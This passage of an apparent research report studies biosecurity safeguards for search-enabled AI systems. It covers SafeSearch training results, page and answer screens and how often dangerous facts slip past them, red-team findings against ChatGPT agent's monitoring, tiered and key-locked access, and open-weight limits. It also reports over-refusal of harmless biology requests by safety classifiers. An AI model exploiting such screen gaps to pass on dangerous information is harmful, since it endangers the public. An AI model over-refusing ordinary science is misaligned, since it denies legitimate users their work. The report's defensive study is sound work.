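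The next table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. WildTeaming consists of 500 harmful requests written as jailbreaks. TriviaQA and HotpotQA are sets of ordinary questions.

| Version of the agent | Harmful, StrongREJECT | Harmful, WildTeaming | Correct, TriviaQA | Correct, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only for accuracy | 36.3% | 87.3% | 54.9% | 38.3% |
| Same agent, unsafe queries blocked | 31.1% | 84.7% | 54.6% | 38.3% |
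| Same agent, unsafe documents removed | 35.2% | 85.7% | 55.1% | 37.9% |
| SafeSearch without the query reward | 5.8% | 3.6% | 54.7% | 37.7% |
| SafeSearch | 0.2% | 1.9% | 54.9% | 39.8% |

SafeSearch almost eliminated harmful answers on these tests without making the agent less accurate. Most of the improvement came from the reward for safe answers, and the query reward removed many of the harmful answers that remained. The agent became safer partly by searching less. It searched on 69% of StrongREJECT requests after accuracy training and on 5% after SafeSearch.

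The same judge model supplied the rewards and scored the results, so the agent may have learned that judge's preferences. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers instead, SafeSearch reduced the harmful rate from 40.6% to 5.9% on StrongREJECT and from 91.5% to 15.7% on WildTeaming. These reductions, about 85% and 83%, are still large but smaller than the "over 90%" that Zhan and colleagues report. The first judge also rated safe answers to StrongREJECT requests as more helpful after SafeSearch, while Claude's ratings showed no change.

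The method worked less well on the 3-billion-parameter model. Its harmful rate on StrongREJECT fell from 63.5% to 15.0%, but its rate on WildTeaming was still 48.9%. The training also made the larger agent refuse more harmless requests. On 300 prompts from a test of unnecessary refusals, it refused 12.1%, compared with 1.0% after accuracy training alone. When trained without the reward for helpfulness, it refused 27.3%.

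Blocking unsafe queries and removing unsafe documents had little effect by themselves. Zhan and colleagues found that the agent could still give a harmful answer when every document it received was safe. An ordinary model can supply the missing information from memory. Removing dangerous documents should prevent harmful answers much more effectively with a filtered model, but nobody has compared the two.

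An agent that declines to search when a request is harmful would also suit a filtered model, which can do little harm without a source. How well this would work on the open web is unknown. Zhan and colleagues tested SafeSearch only on the two smaller Qwen models and with old Wikipedia articles, and they expect open-web results to contain more dangerous material that is harder to filter.

### Screening pages before the model reads them

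A page screen checks the text that search returns and withholds dangerous pages from the model. Checking the text itself makes sense because, in earlier studies, considerable harm remained both when pages were fetched separately from the harmful request and when safety prompts were added.

The difficulty is that the same fact often appears on many pages, and the model needs only one of them. Suppose that a screen misses 5% of dangerous pages and that ten pages carry the same fact. Both numbers are invented. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one page gets through is

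$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%.$$

If the misses coincide completely, so that the screen catches all ten pages or none of them, the chance that at least one gets through is 5%. Real screens should fall between this case and fully independent misses. For example, a screen might miss every page on 4% of subjects and about 1% of pages on the others, which still averages 5%. At least one of the ten pages would then get through about 14% of the time.

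If ten pages contain a fact and the screen's misses are independent, it could miss only about one page in 200 to keep the chance of at least one getting through at 5%. With 40 pages and the original 5% miss rate, at least one would get through 87% of the time. A screen that performs well on single pages can therefore do very little to hide a widely published fact, though it could work quite well for a fact that appears on only one or two pages.

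Coinciding misses help the host in this calculation, whereas they weaken a page screen and an answer screen used together.

The 40% figure also assumes that the model continues until it has tried all ten pages. A host could instead end the search at the first blocked page. The model would then get the fact only if the screen missed the first dangerous page it opened, which has a 5% chance. But this would interrupt many honest users. If the screen wrongly blocks 1% of harmless pages and a long search opens 30 pages, about 26% of harmless searches would end early. Ending the search at the third blocked page is a better compromise. The chance of getting the fact rises to 14%, but only 0.3% of harmless searches end early. These figures assume that the screen's errors are independent. In practice, false alarms would cluster in biology, so biologists would be interrupted much more often than other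 users.

Page screening would have to be much better than the off-the-shelf classifier that Nawal and colleagues tested, which missed most harmful pages. It would also have to cover everything the model can read, including tables, images and long appendices. A host with its own index can do most of the screening in advance, but pages from the live web need a quick check each time they are retrieved.

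It is unclear whether any large host screens pages for dangerous science before its model reads them. OpenAI's monitor for ChatGPT agent covers calls to external tools, and possibly the text those tools return. Anthropic's *Web search tool* describes an optional step called dynamic filtering, in which Claude writes code to discard search results before they enter its context. This step selects for relevance, so it would keep a dangerous page that answered the question well, but it shows that a host can process pages before the model reads them without making search unusable.

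### Screening answers

An answer screen checks what the model has written, so it can catch dangerous content from a page, from the model's memory or from a combination of both. Large developers describe this control in more detail than any other. Wei explained that Anthropic prefers it to filtering for chemical and biological weapons.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a two-tier monitor that covers all conversations with the model. Fast classifiers first flag content about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A reasoning model then compares the response with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. In higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the model's internal activity and pauses the answer partway through while a separate check assesses whether it is harmful.

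When SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards in place, the model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But it answered 95.3% of the harmless requests, down from 99%. SecureBio had noted that the answers GPT-5.6 Sol should have refused to give varied in risk, so not all such answers from Astra would be dangerous. The summary doesn't mention whether the model could search during the test.

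Anthropic's monitoring is similar. A probe of Claude's internal activity screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, adding about 1% to computing costs. This screening might be less precise for a filtered model than for an ordinary one, because the probe depends on how the model represents the dangerous subject. Rathi and Radford's probes of filtered models had this problem with fields of medicine. A host that filters its training data may need a separate classifier trained on the subject.

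Answer screens block a lot of useful work. In a post about its Fable 5 model, Anthropic says it deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin for error, and that this margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier launches. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports an update that, in testing, cut switches to a weaker model after biology questions by about 85%. The earlier version had therefore been switching models on many ordinary questions, such as requests to interpret laboratory results. OpenAI's monitor also restricts help with some laboratory work that has legitimate uses, such as troubleshooting experiments with respiratory viruses.

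Search creates two further problems for answer screens. One is that an answer can be dangerous without containing dangerous text, because it can send the user to a page that does. Two virologists who tested ChatGPT agent found it better than earlier models at giving accurate citations and web addresses, including for obscure publications. A host that blocks an answer should therefore also withhold the answer's list of sources.

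The other problem is that users can often watch an agent work. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT agent might briefly show disallowed information in a summary of its reasoning or its record of actions, even when the monitor then blocked the final answer. It considered the risk limited because these summaries were unlikely to contain enough detail.

The best published test of the whole system with browsing turned on was done on the same 2025 product. Sixteen specialists with relevant doctorates tried to get dangerous biological information out of an early version. They sent OpenAI 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded its internal thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI then either fixed the weakness or decided after review that its rules allowed the content. The safety organisation FAR.AI also tested the product for 40 hours and found three ways past some of the defences, but none past all of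 them. It warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, so an attacker who defeated that monitoring might defeat the rest.

### Controls for customers and controls for everyone

Most documented controls over sources are options for customers. Besides the site lists, OpenAI lets customers who build on its models choose saved pages instead of the live web. Anthropic's search tool lets customers cap the number of searches. Anthropic's *Web search and web fetch* explains that a list of permitted network addresses controls which pages the Claude Desktop app can fetch when an organisation runs it through an outside provider. Search runs on the provider's servers, so the organisation has to control it separately.

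| Control | Who decides | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or blocked sites (OpenAI, Anthropic) | The customer | That customer's product |
| Saved pages only, for products built on OpenAI's models | The customer | That customer's product |
| Saved pages only, in ChatGPT workspaces | OpenAI or a workspace administrator | All or some members; default in some regulated workspaces |
| Search from the company's own index (AWS) | AWS, by default | Users of Bedrock's search tool |
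| Permitted network addresses (Claude Desktop with an outside provider) | The organisation | Its own users |
| Misuse monitor (OpenAI) | OpenAI | All conversations with GPT-6 Astra |
| Probe and classifier (Anthropic) | Anthropic | All traffic to the models that use them |

The customer options protect an organisation from bad sources and leaks of its own data, but they don't protect the public from a customer who wants dangerous material, because that customer can leave them off. Even careful customers can get less protection than they expect. OpenAI's older preview version of its search tool searches the live web even when a customer has limited it to saved pages, and its older Chat Completions interface doesn't support site lists.

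To protect the public, a host would have to apply an index filter or blocked list to every user, whatever settings the customer chooses. Customers could narrow the sources further but couldn't restore what the host had removed. The search documentation from OpenAI and Anthropic describes no such compulsory list for dangerous science. One could exist without being documented, since publishing it would tell people where to find dangerous material.

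## Giving different users different knowledge, and the limit set by open weights

Blocking a paper for every user also keeps it from vaccine researchers who have a good reason to read it. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a benchmark that takes this into account by sorting 542 biology prompts into three tiers. The top tier covers a few very dangerous topics that SecureBio thinks developers should restrict. The middle tier covers risky topics that verified researchers should be able to discuss, and the bottom tier covers harmless or borderline biology that should be open to everyone.

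Services that treat all users alike handle these tiers badly. In early November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of the prompts in the upper two tiers but answered only 56.7% of those in the bottom tier, up from 37.3% a week earlier. xAI's Grok 4.7 answered nearly all of the bottom-tier prompts but refused only about 80% of those in the upper two. If a host knew which users were verified researchers, it could open the middle tier to them alone.

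### A store that only vetted users can search

Retrieval weakens a filter, but it also lets a provider return the filtered knowledge to chosen users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this in a footnote to the first version of their paper. The provider would keep dual-use knowledge, meaning knowledge with both beneficial and harmful uses, out of the weights and put it in a database. Everyone would use the same model, but it could search the database only when working for a trusted user. The model only needs to read documents on a subject it wasn't trained on, which the open-book test showed it can do.

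The footnote limits the idea to closed-weight models, where the provider runs the retrieval software. A working service would also need the software, not the model, to check each user's permission, because a user could talk a model into believing a false claim about their job. The provider would have to keep the store's text from reaching public sessions through web search, using the index filters and page screens already described. If the developer trains later models on user conversations, it must exclude those with vetted users, or the store's contents will end up in the public model's weights.

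Circuit breaking conflicts with this design because it stops the model from using documents on the blocked subject. However, O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking as small sets of extra weights in six layers, which a host could perhaps load for public sessions and leave out for vetted ones. This would give public sessions some protection against dangerous pages that the screens missed. The experiments tested models with and without circuit breaking, but not a service that switches between them.

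The store should hold only some of what the filter removed. Under SecureBio's scheme, it would contain middle-tier material, while the top tier would stay out or require much stricter approval.

### A second model for specialists

O'Brien has also proposed training two models from the same filtered starting point. The developer would give one copy the usual assistant training and offer it to the public. O'Brien expects this copy to suit more than 99% of users and suggests it might be useful up to about the first year of a PhD. The developer would train the other copy further on the removed text and other sensitive material, then give it assistant training too. Only people who register in advance, such as biologists, could use this copy.

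The proposal assumes that a small group of scientists needs the dual-use knowledge and that the danger comes mainly from the general public. The second assumption is debatable. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggested that people with some university biology may gain more from a model than novices, and many registered users would have at least that much training. Registration would exclude most people who might misuse the model, but those it admitted would be more capable of misusing it.

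Rathi and Radford suggest a similar pair of models and argue that the developer wouldn't have to train the second one from scratch. They trained models of up to 521 million parameters and varied when filtering began. Starting 40% of the way through training was about a tenth as effective as filtering from the beginning. They infer that most of the benefit comes from filtering early in training, so a developer could add the removed content back later at reasonable cost, though doing so would still be expensive for an attacker.

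That experiment doesn't quite test the claim. The models were trained on medical text early but not later, whereas a specialist model would be trained on it only at the end. The same study's fine-tuning attacks are more relevant because they trained filtered models on medical text until the models predicted it as well as the unfiltered model did. Larger models needed a smaller share of their original training computation to catch up. This suggests that restoring a subject takes relatively less computation as models grow, although predicting medical text well isn't the same as answering medical questions correctly.

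The figures from *Deep Ignorance* allow a rough estimate of the cost. The strong filter removed 8.4% of the documents in a 500-billion-token phase and 9.4% in a 50-billion-token phase. If those documents were of average length, they contained

$$0.084 \times 500 + 0.094 \times 50 \approx 47 \text{ billion tokens},$$

and training on them once would take about 8.5% of the original computation. The documents that the lightest filter removed would take about 1%. Scientific papers tend to be longer than web pages, so both figures could be too low. Even so, adding the text back should cost far less than a second full training run.

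An attacker could do the same training but would have to find the text first. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to publish the data their filter removed. Their own attack used about 300 million tokens and left the filtered models below the unfiltered one, while even the 1% estimate amounts to 5.5 billion tokens. For stronger protection, the developer could train the model against the unwanted knowledge, as Glarou and Jaggi did, but then its own specialist copy, like an attacker's, would probably need much more text to learn the subject.

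### Which gives better answers?

A store and a specialist model help in different ways, which we can compare using the earlier invented task that requires five separate facts. The filtered model knows each fact with probability 0.05, and the specialist model with probability 0.6. Searching the open web supplies a fact with probability 0.504. Suppose that a well-organised store contains every fact, and that the model finds each one 95% of the time and uses what it finds correctly 90% of the time. The store then supplies a fact with probability 0.855. The table shows how often a vetted scientist would get all five facts.

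| Invented case | Open web | Curated store |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 4% | 48% |
| Specialist model | 33% | 74% |

With these numbers, the filtered model does better with a good document store than the specialist model does with the open web. Organising the documents well may therefore help more than putting the knowledge back into the weights, and a developer could do both.

The calculation favours the store, however, because it covers only written facts that the model would search for. When an experiment fails, a scientist may want help finding a mistake that nobody has noticed. A model that never learned the subject might not recognise the mistake, so it wouldn't search for the relevant facts. The specialist model should be better at this kind of work, and at understanding papers that leave out background their readers already have.

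### Removable modules and secret keys

Developers can also put restricted knowledge in a separate part of the model. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier systems of this kind. AdapterSwap keeps each subject in its own adapter, a small set of added weights, and controls which adapters can be loaded for a request. FlexOlmo consists of modules that developers train independently and can include or leave out. A host could load a biology module only for vetted users. If the model's weights were released openly, the developer would have to hold that module back or send it securely to approved users, who could then pass it on.

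El Feghali and colleagues propose a design that puts both versions in a single public download. It uses a secret key, which is a list of instructions for rearranging about 5% of the model's weights. Earlier researchers had instead trained models to unlock when the user typed a password into the prompt, but others could recover the locked abilities by fine-tuning on a few examples.

1. The developer picks the weights that the key will move. The key swaps attention heads and single neurons between layers.
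2. The model trains on ordinary text in both arrangements, and the public arrangement learns to rely on the weights that stay in place.
3. The developer freezes those weights and trains the movable ones on the restricted text, using the keyed arrangement.

In the last step, the training minimises

$$L_{\text{private}} + \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{before}} \,\|\, p_{\text{after}}\bigr).$$

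$L_{\text{private}}$ is the keyed model's error on the restricted text. The KL term measures how much this step has changed the public model's predictions on ordinary text, and $\beta$ sets the weight of that term.

The separation was clean in small models. A 180-million-parameter model recalled all 400 invented biographies with the key and none without it. A 650-million-parameter model learned Spanish from 4 billion tokens, but only in the keyed arrangement. In a test of instruction-following, the keyed version won more than 85% of comparisons and the public version about 15%. Training the keyed arrangement on only every twentieth step added about 5% to pretraining computation and did not harm the public version. Training it more often improved the keyed version only slightly.

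El Feghali and colleagues report that the lock resists fine-tuning and the theft of part of the key. They used Spanish and invented biographies as stand-ins because models this small can't show sensitive abilities. Unlike filtering, the design leaves the restricted knowledge in every download, so one leaked key would unlock all the copies. The key also controls only stored knowledge, so the public version could presumably still read a dangerous page that a search tool gave it.

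### Revocation, logging and leaks

The three designs differ most in what the developer can do after something goes wrong.

| | Vetted store | Hosted specialist model | Key-locked open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Choosing, reviewing and updating documents | Further training, then separate safety tests and servers | About 5% more pretraining, plus training on the restricted text |
| Quality of answers | Good on documented facts, weaker at noticing errors | Good at both, if the retraining works | Shown only in small models |
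| Revocation | Close an account or delete a document | Close an account; removing a fact means more training | Impossible once a user has the key |
| Logging | Every query, document and answer | Questions and answers | None if the user runs it privately |
| Worst leak | An organised collection of dangerous text | Weights that contain the knowledge | A key that unlocks every copy |

The store gives the host the most control over each user. Suppose it holds 20,000 documents and each account can open 20 a day. A thief who used a stolen account for a week could open at most 140 documents, or 0.7% of the collection, and the host would know which ones. With a specialist model, the host could read the thief's questions and the answers, but it couldn't limit access document by document. Detailed logs can be a problem for honest users, though, because a company may not want an AI provider to keep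 a record of its unpublished research.

A theft of the whole store would be much worse, because anyone with the stolen text could use it to train the filtered knowledge back into an open-weight model. That text would otherwise be hard to collect. Few researchers need the whole store, so it could be split by field, which would limit the damage.

### Trusted access to biology models in 2026

OpenAI already restricts one biology model, GPT-Rosalind, to approved users. The model is specialised for life-sciences research, in areas such as medicinal chemistry and genomics. OpenAI opened it to different groups during 2026.

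| Date | Who became eligible |
|---|---|
| May 29 | Vetted developers and US government partners working on biodefence, public health and pandemic preparedness |
| September 11 | Eligible organisations worldwide |
| October 15 | Eligible academic laboratories, with sponsored access |

OpenAI intended the May expansion, announced in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, to give an advantage to people who prevent and respond to biological threats. The model left its research preview in September. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026) says eligible organisations will also get later Rosalind models as they come out. Organisations request access through a form. Under the academic plan, described in OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*, researchers apply on behalf of their laboratory.

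Rosalind is the closest existing product to the specialist half of O'Brien's pair, though OpenAI didn't necessarily make it by training a filtered model on the removed text. Restricting who can use it is only one layer of protection. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists "trust-based access" alongside safeguards in the model's behaviour and the surrounding system, including some specifically for biology and chemistry.

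Approving whole organisations is practical because a university or company has a public record that a provider can check. But the provider learns little from this check about the individual students, visitors and staff in a laboratory, and somebody has to keep the laboratory's list of users up to date as people join and leave.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes checks that become stricter as models become more capable. Models for learning and the weaker research models would be widely available. The more capable research models could require registration, proof of identity, acceptance of a use policy and monitoring. These checks are meant to make an identifiable person accountable for each use, keep a record of what they did and provide a way to intervene.

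The proposal would allow some of these models to be "gated downloads", which approved users could run themselves. For dangerous knowledge, this is much weaker than hosted access, because the developer knows who took the first copy but can't see what they do with it or take it back. Even with hosted access, a qualified scientist who plans to misuse a model can pass every identity check, so the host still has to watch how people use it.

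### Restricting data at its source

Vetting one model's users does little to limit access to text that anyone can find online. Restricting the data at its source would limit access more. A journal or database could publish a study's results but release the most sensitive details only to approved researchers. If nobody leaked those details, they would be missing from every developer's training text and every search engine, so the restriction would also apply to unfiltered models and to people working without AI.

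AI safety research has small precedents for restricting access. The WMDP team asks researchers to apply for access to its collection of sensitive biology papers, and O'Brien and colleagues withheld the text their filter removed. But both restrictions apply only to the collections, and many of the documents in them are public.

Keeping a collection of documents private hinders fine-tuning much more than search, because an attacker needs a large collection for fine-tuning, while a search agent may need only one paper. To stop the agent, somebody has to restrict that paper before it goes online, because afterwards there may be copies that nobody can withdraw.

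Restricting data makes it harder for other scientists to check a result or build on it, and somebody must decide which details are too dangerous to publish. These drawbacks are easier to justify for a small amount of exceptionally dangerous data than for a whole field. Controlled databases would also work well with the vetted store, because an approved researcher could let a hosted model search the restricted database during a session. The permission check would then protect text that isn't available elsewhere, instead of only controlling which model may read a public paper.

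### Where the developer's control ends

Vetted stores, hosted specialist models and the source controls described earlier depend on the host running the software around the model. Whoever runs an open-weight model chooses that software, including the search tool, the documents and any screens. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can release a screen along with the weights, but users can easily turn it off.

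Developers also can't undo a mistake in a model once they have released its weights. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't do that with gpt-oss-120b because users have their own copies, and people were downloading the model more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

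A harmless test shows how easily an open-weight model can be given a search tool. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a post on the blog bede.im, describes how a researcher asked several models to investigate a method for preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The open-weight models all answered, using software of the researcher's choice with add-ons for searching and reading PDFs. DeepSeek's V4 Pro took under four minutes and cost five cents, and the molecular biologist who had written the question gave its report 85%. Claude Opus 5, which also answered, got 75%.

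One question with one grader is weak evidence about which model is best. The researchers also reached the open models through an online service, which could have screened the requests. Someone with a private copy wouldn't face that screening. The test does show that strict safeguards on hosted models give scientists with ordinary questions a reason to move to models that nobody monitors. A trusted-access programme that is quick to join could keep some of these scientists on services where the host can still see misuse.

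A developer who wants to release the weights has fewer measures to choose from. The effect of filtering the training data remains in a downloaded copy, and undoing it by fine-tuning takes a long time. Casper and colleagues conclude from existing studies that filtering is more durable when it removes a whole scientific or engineering field than when it removes a niche topic. Such broad filtering is harder to use in an open release, because everyone who downloads the model gets the same file, whereas a host can give specialists the missing knowledge in another way. To supply the missing field to approved users, the developer of an open model would have to send them extra weights or a key, either of which could leak.

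Circuit breaking can stop a downloaded model from using a retrieved page, but only until someone fine-tunes the model. Restricting data at its source works no matter how the user has changed the model, as long as the data hasn't leaked. Casper and colleagues think resistance to tampering can at best make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous", since enough training on enough data will undo any safeguard inside a model.

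Testing before release is therefore especially important, because the developer can still decide to keep the weights private. The tests should give the model a browser and remove its refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and should also include fine-tuning on the filtered subject. Casper and colleagues also recommend research on staged release, in which a developer offers limited access first and watches how people use the model. The developer could use that stage to compare what users achieve with and without search. Published weights will still be in circulation when search tools improve, so a test result just below the developer's limit isn't a good reason to publish them.
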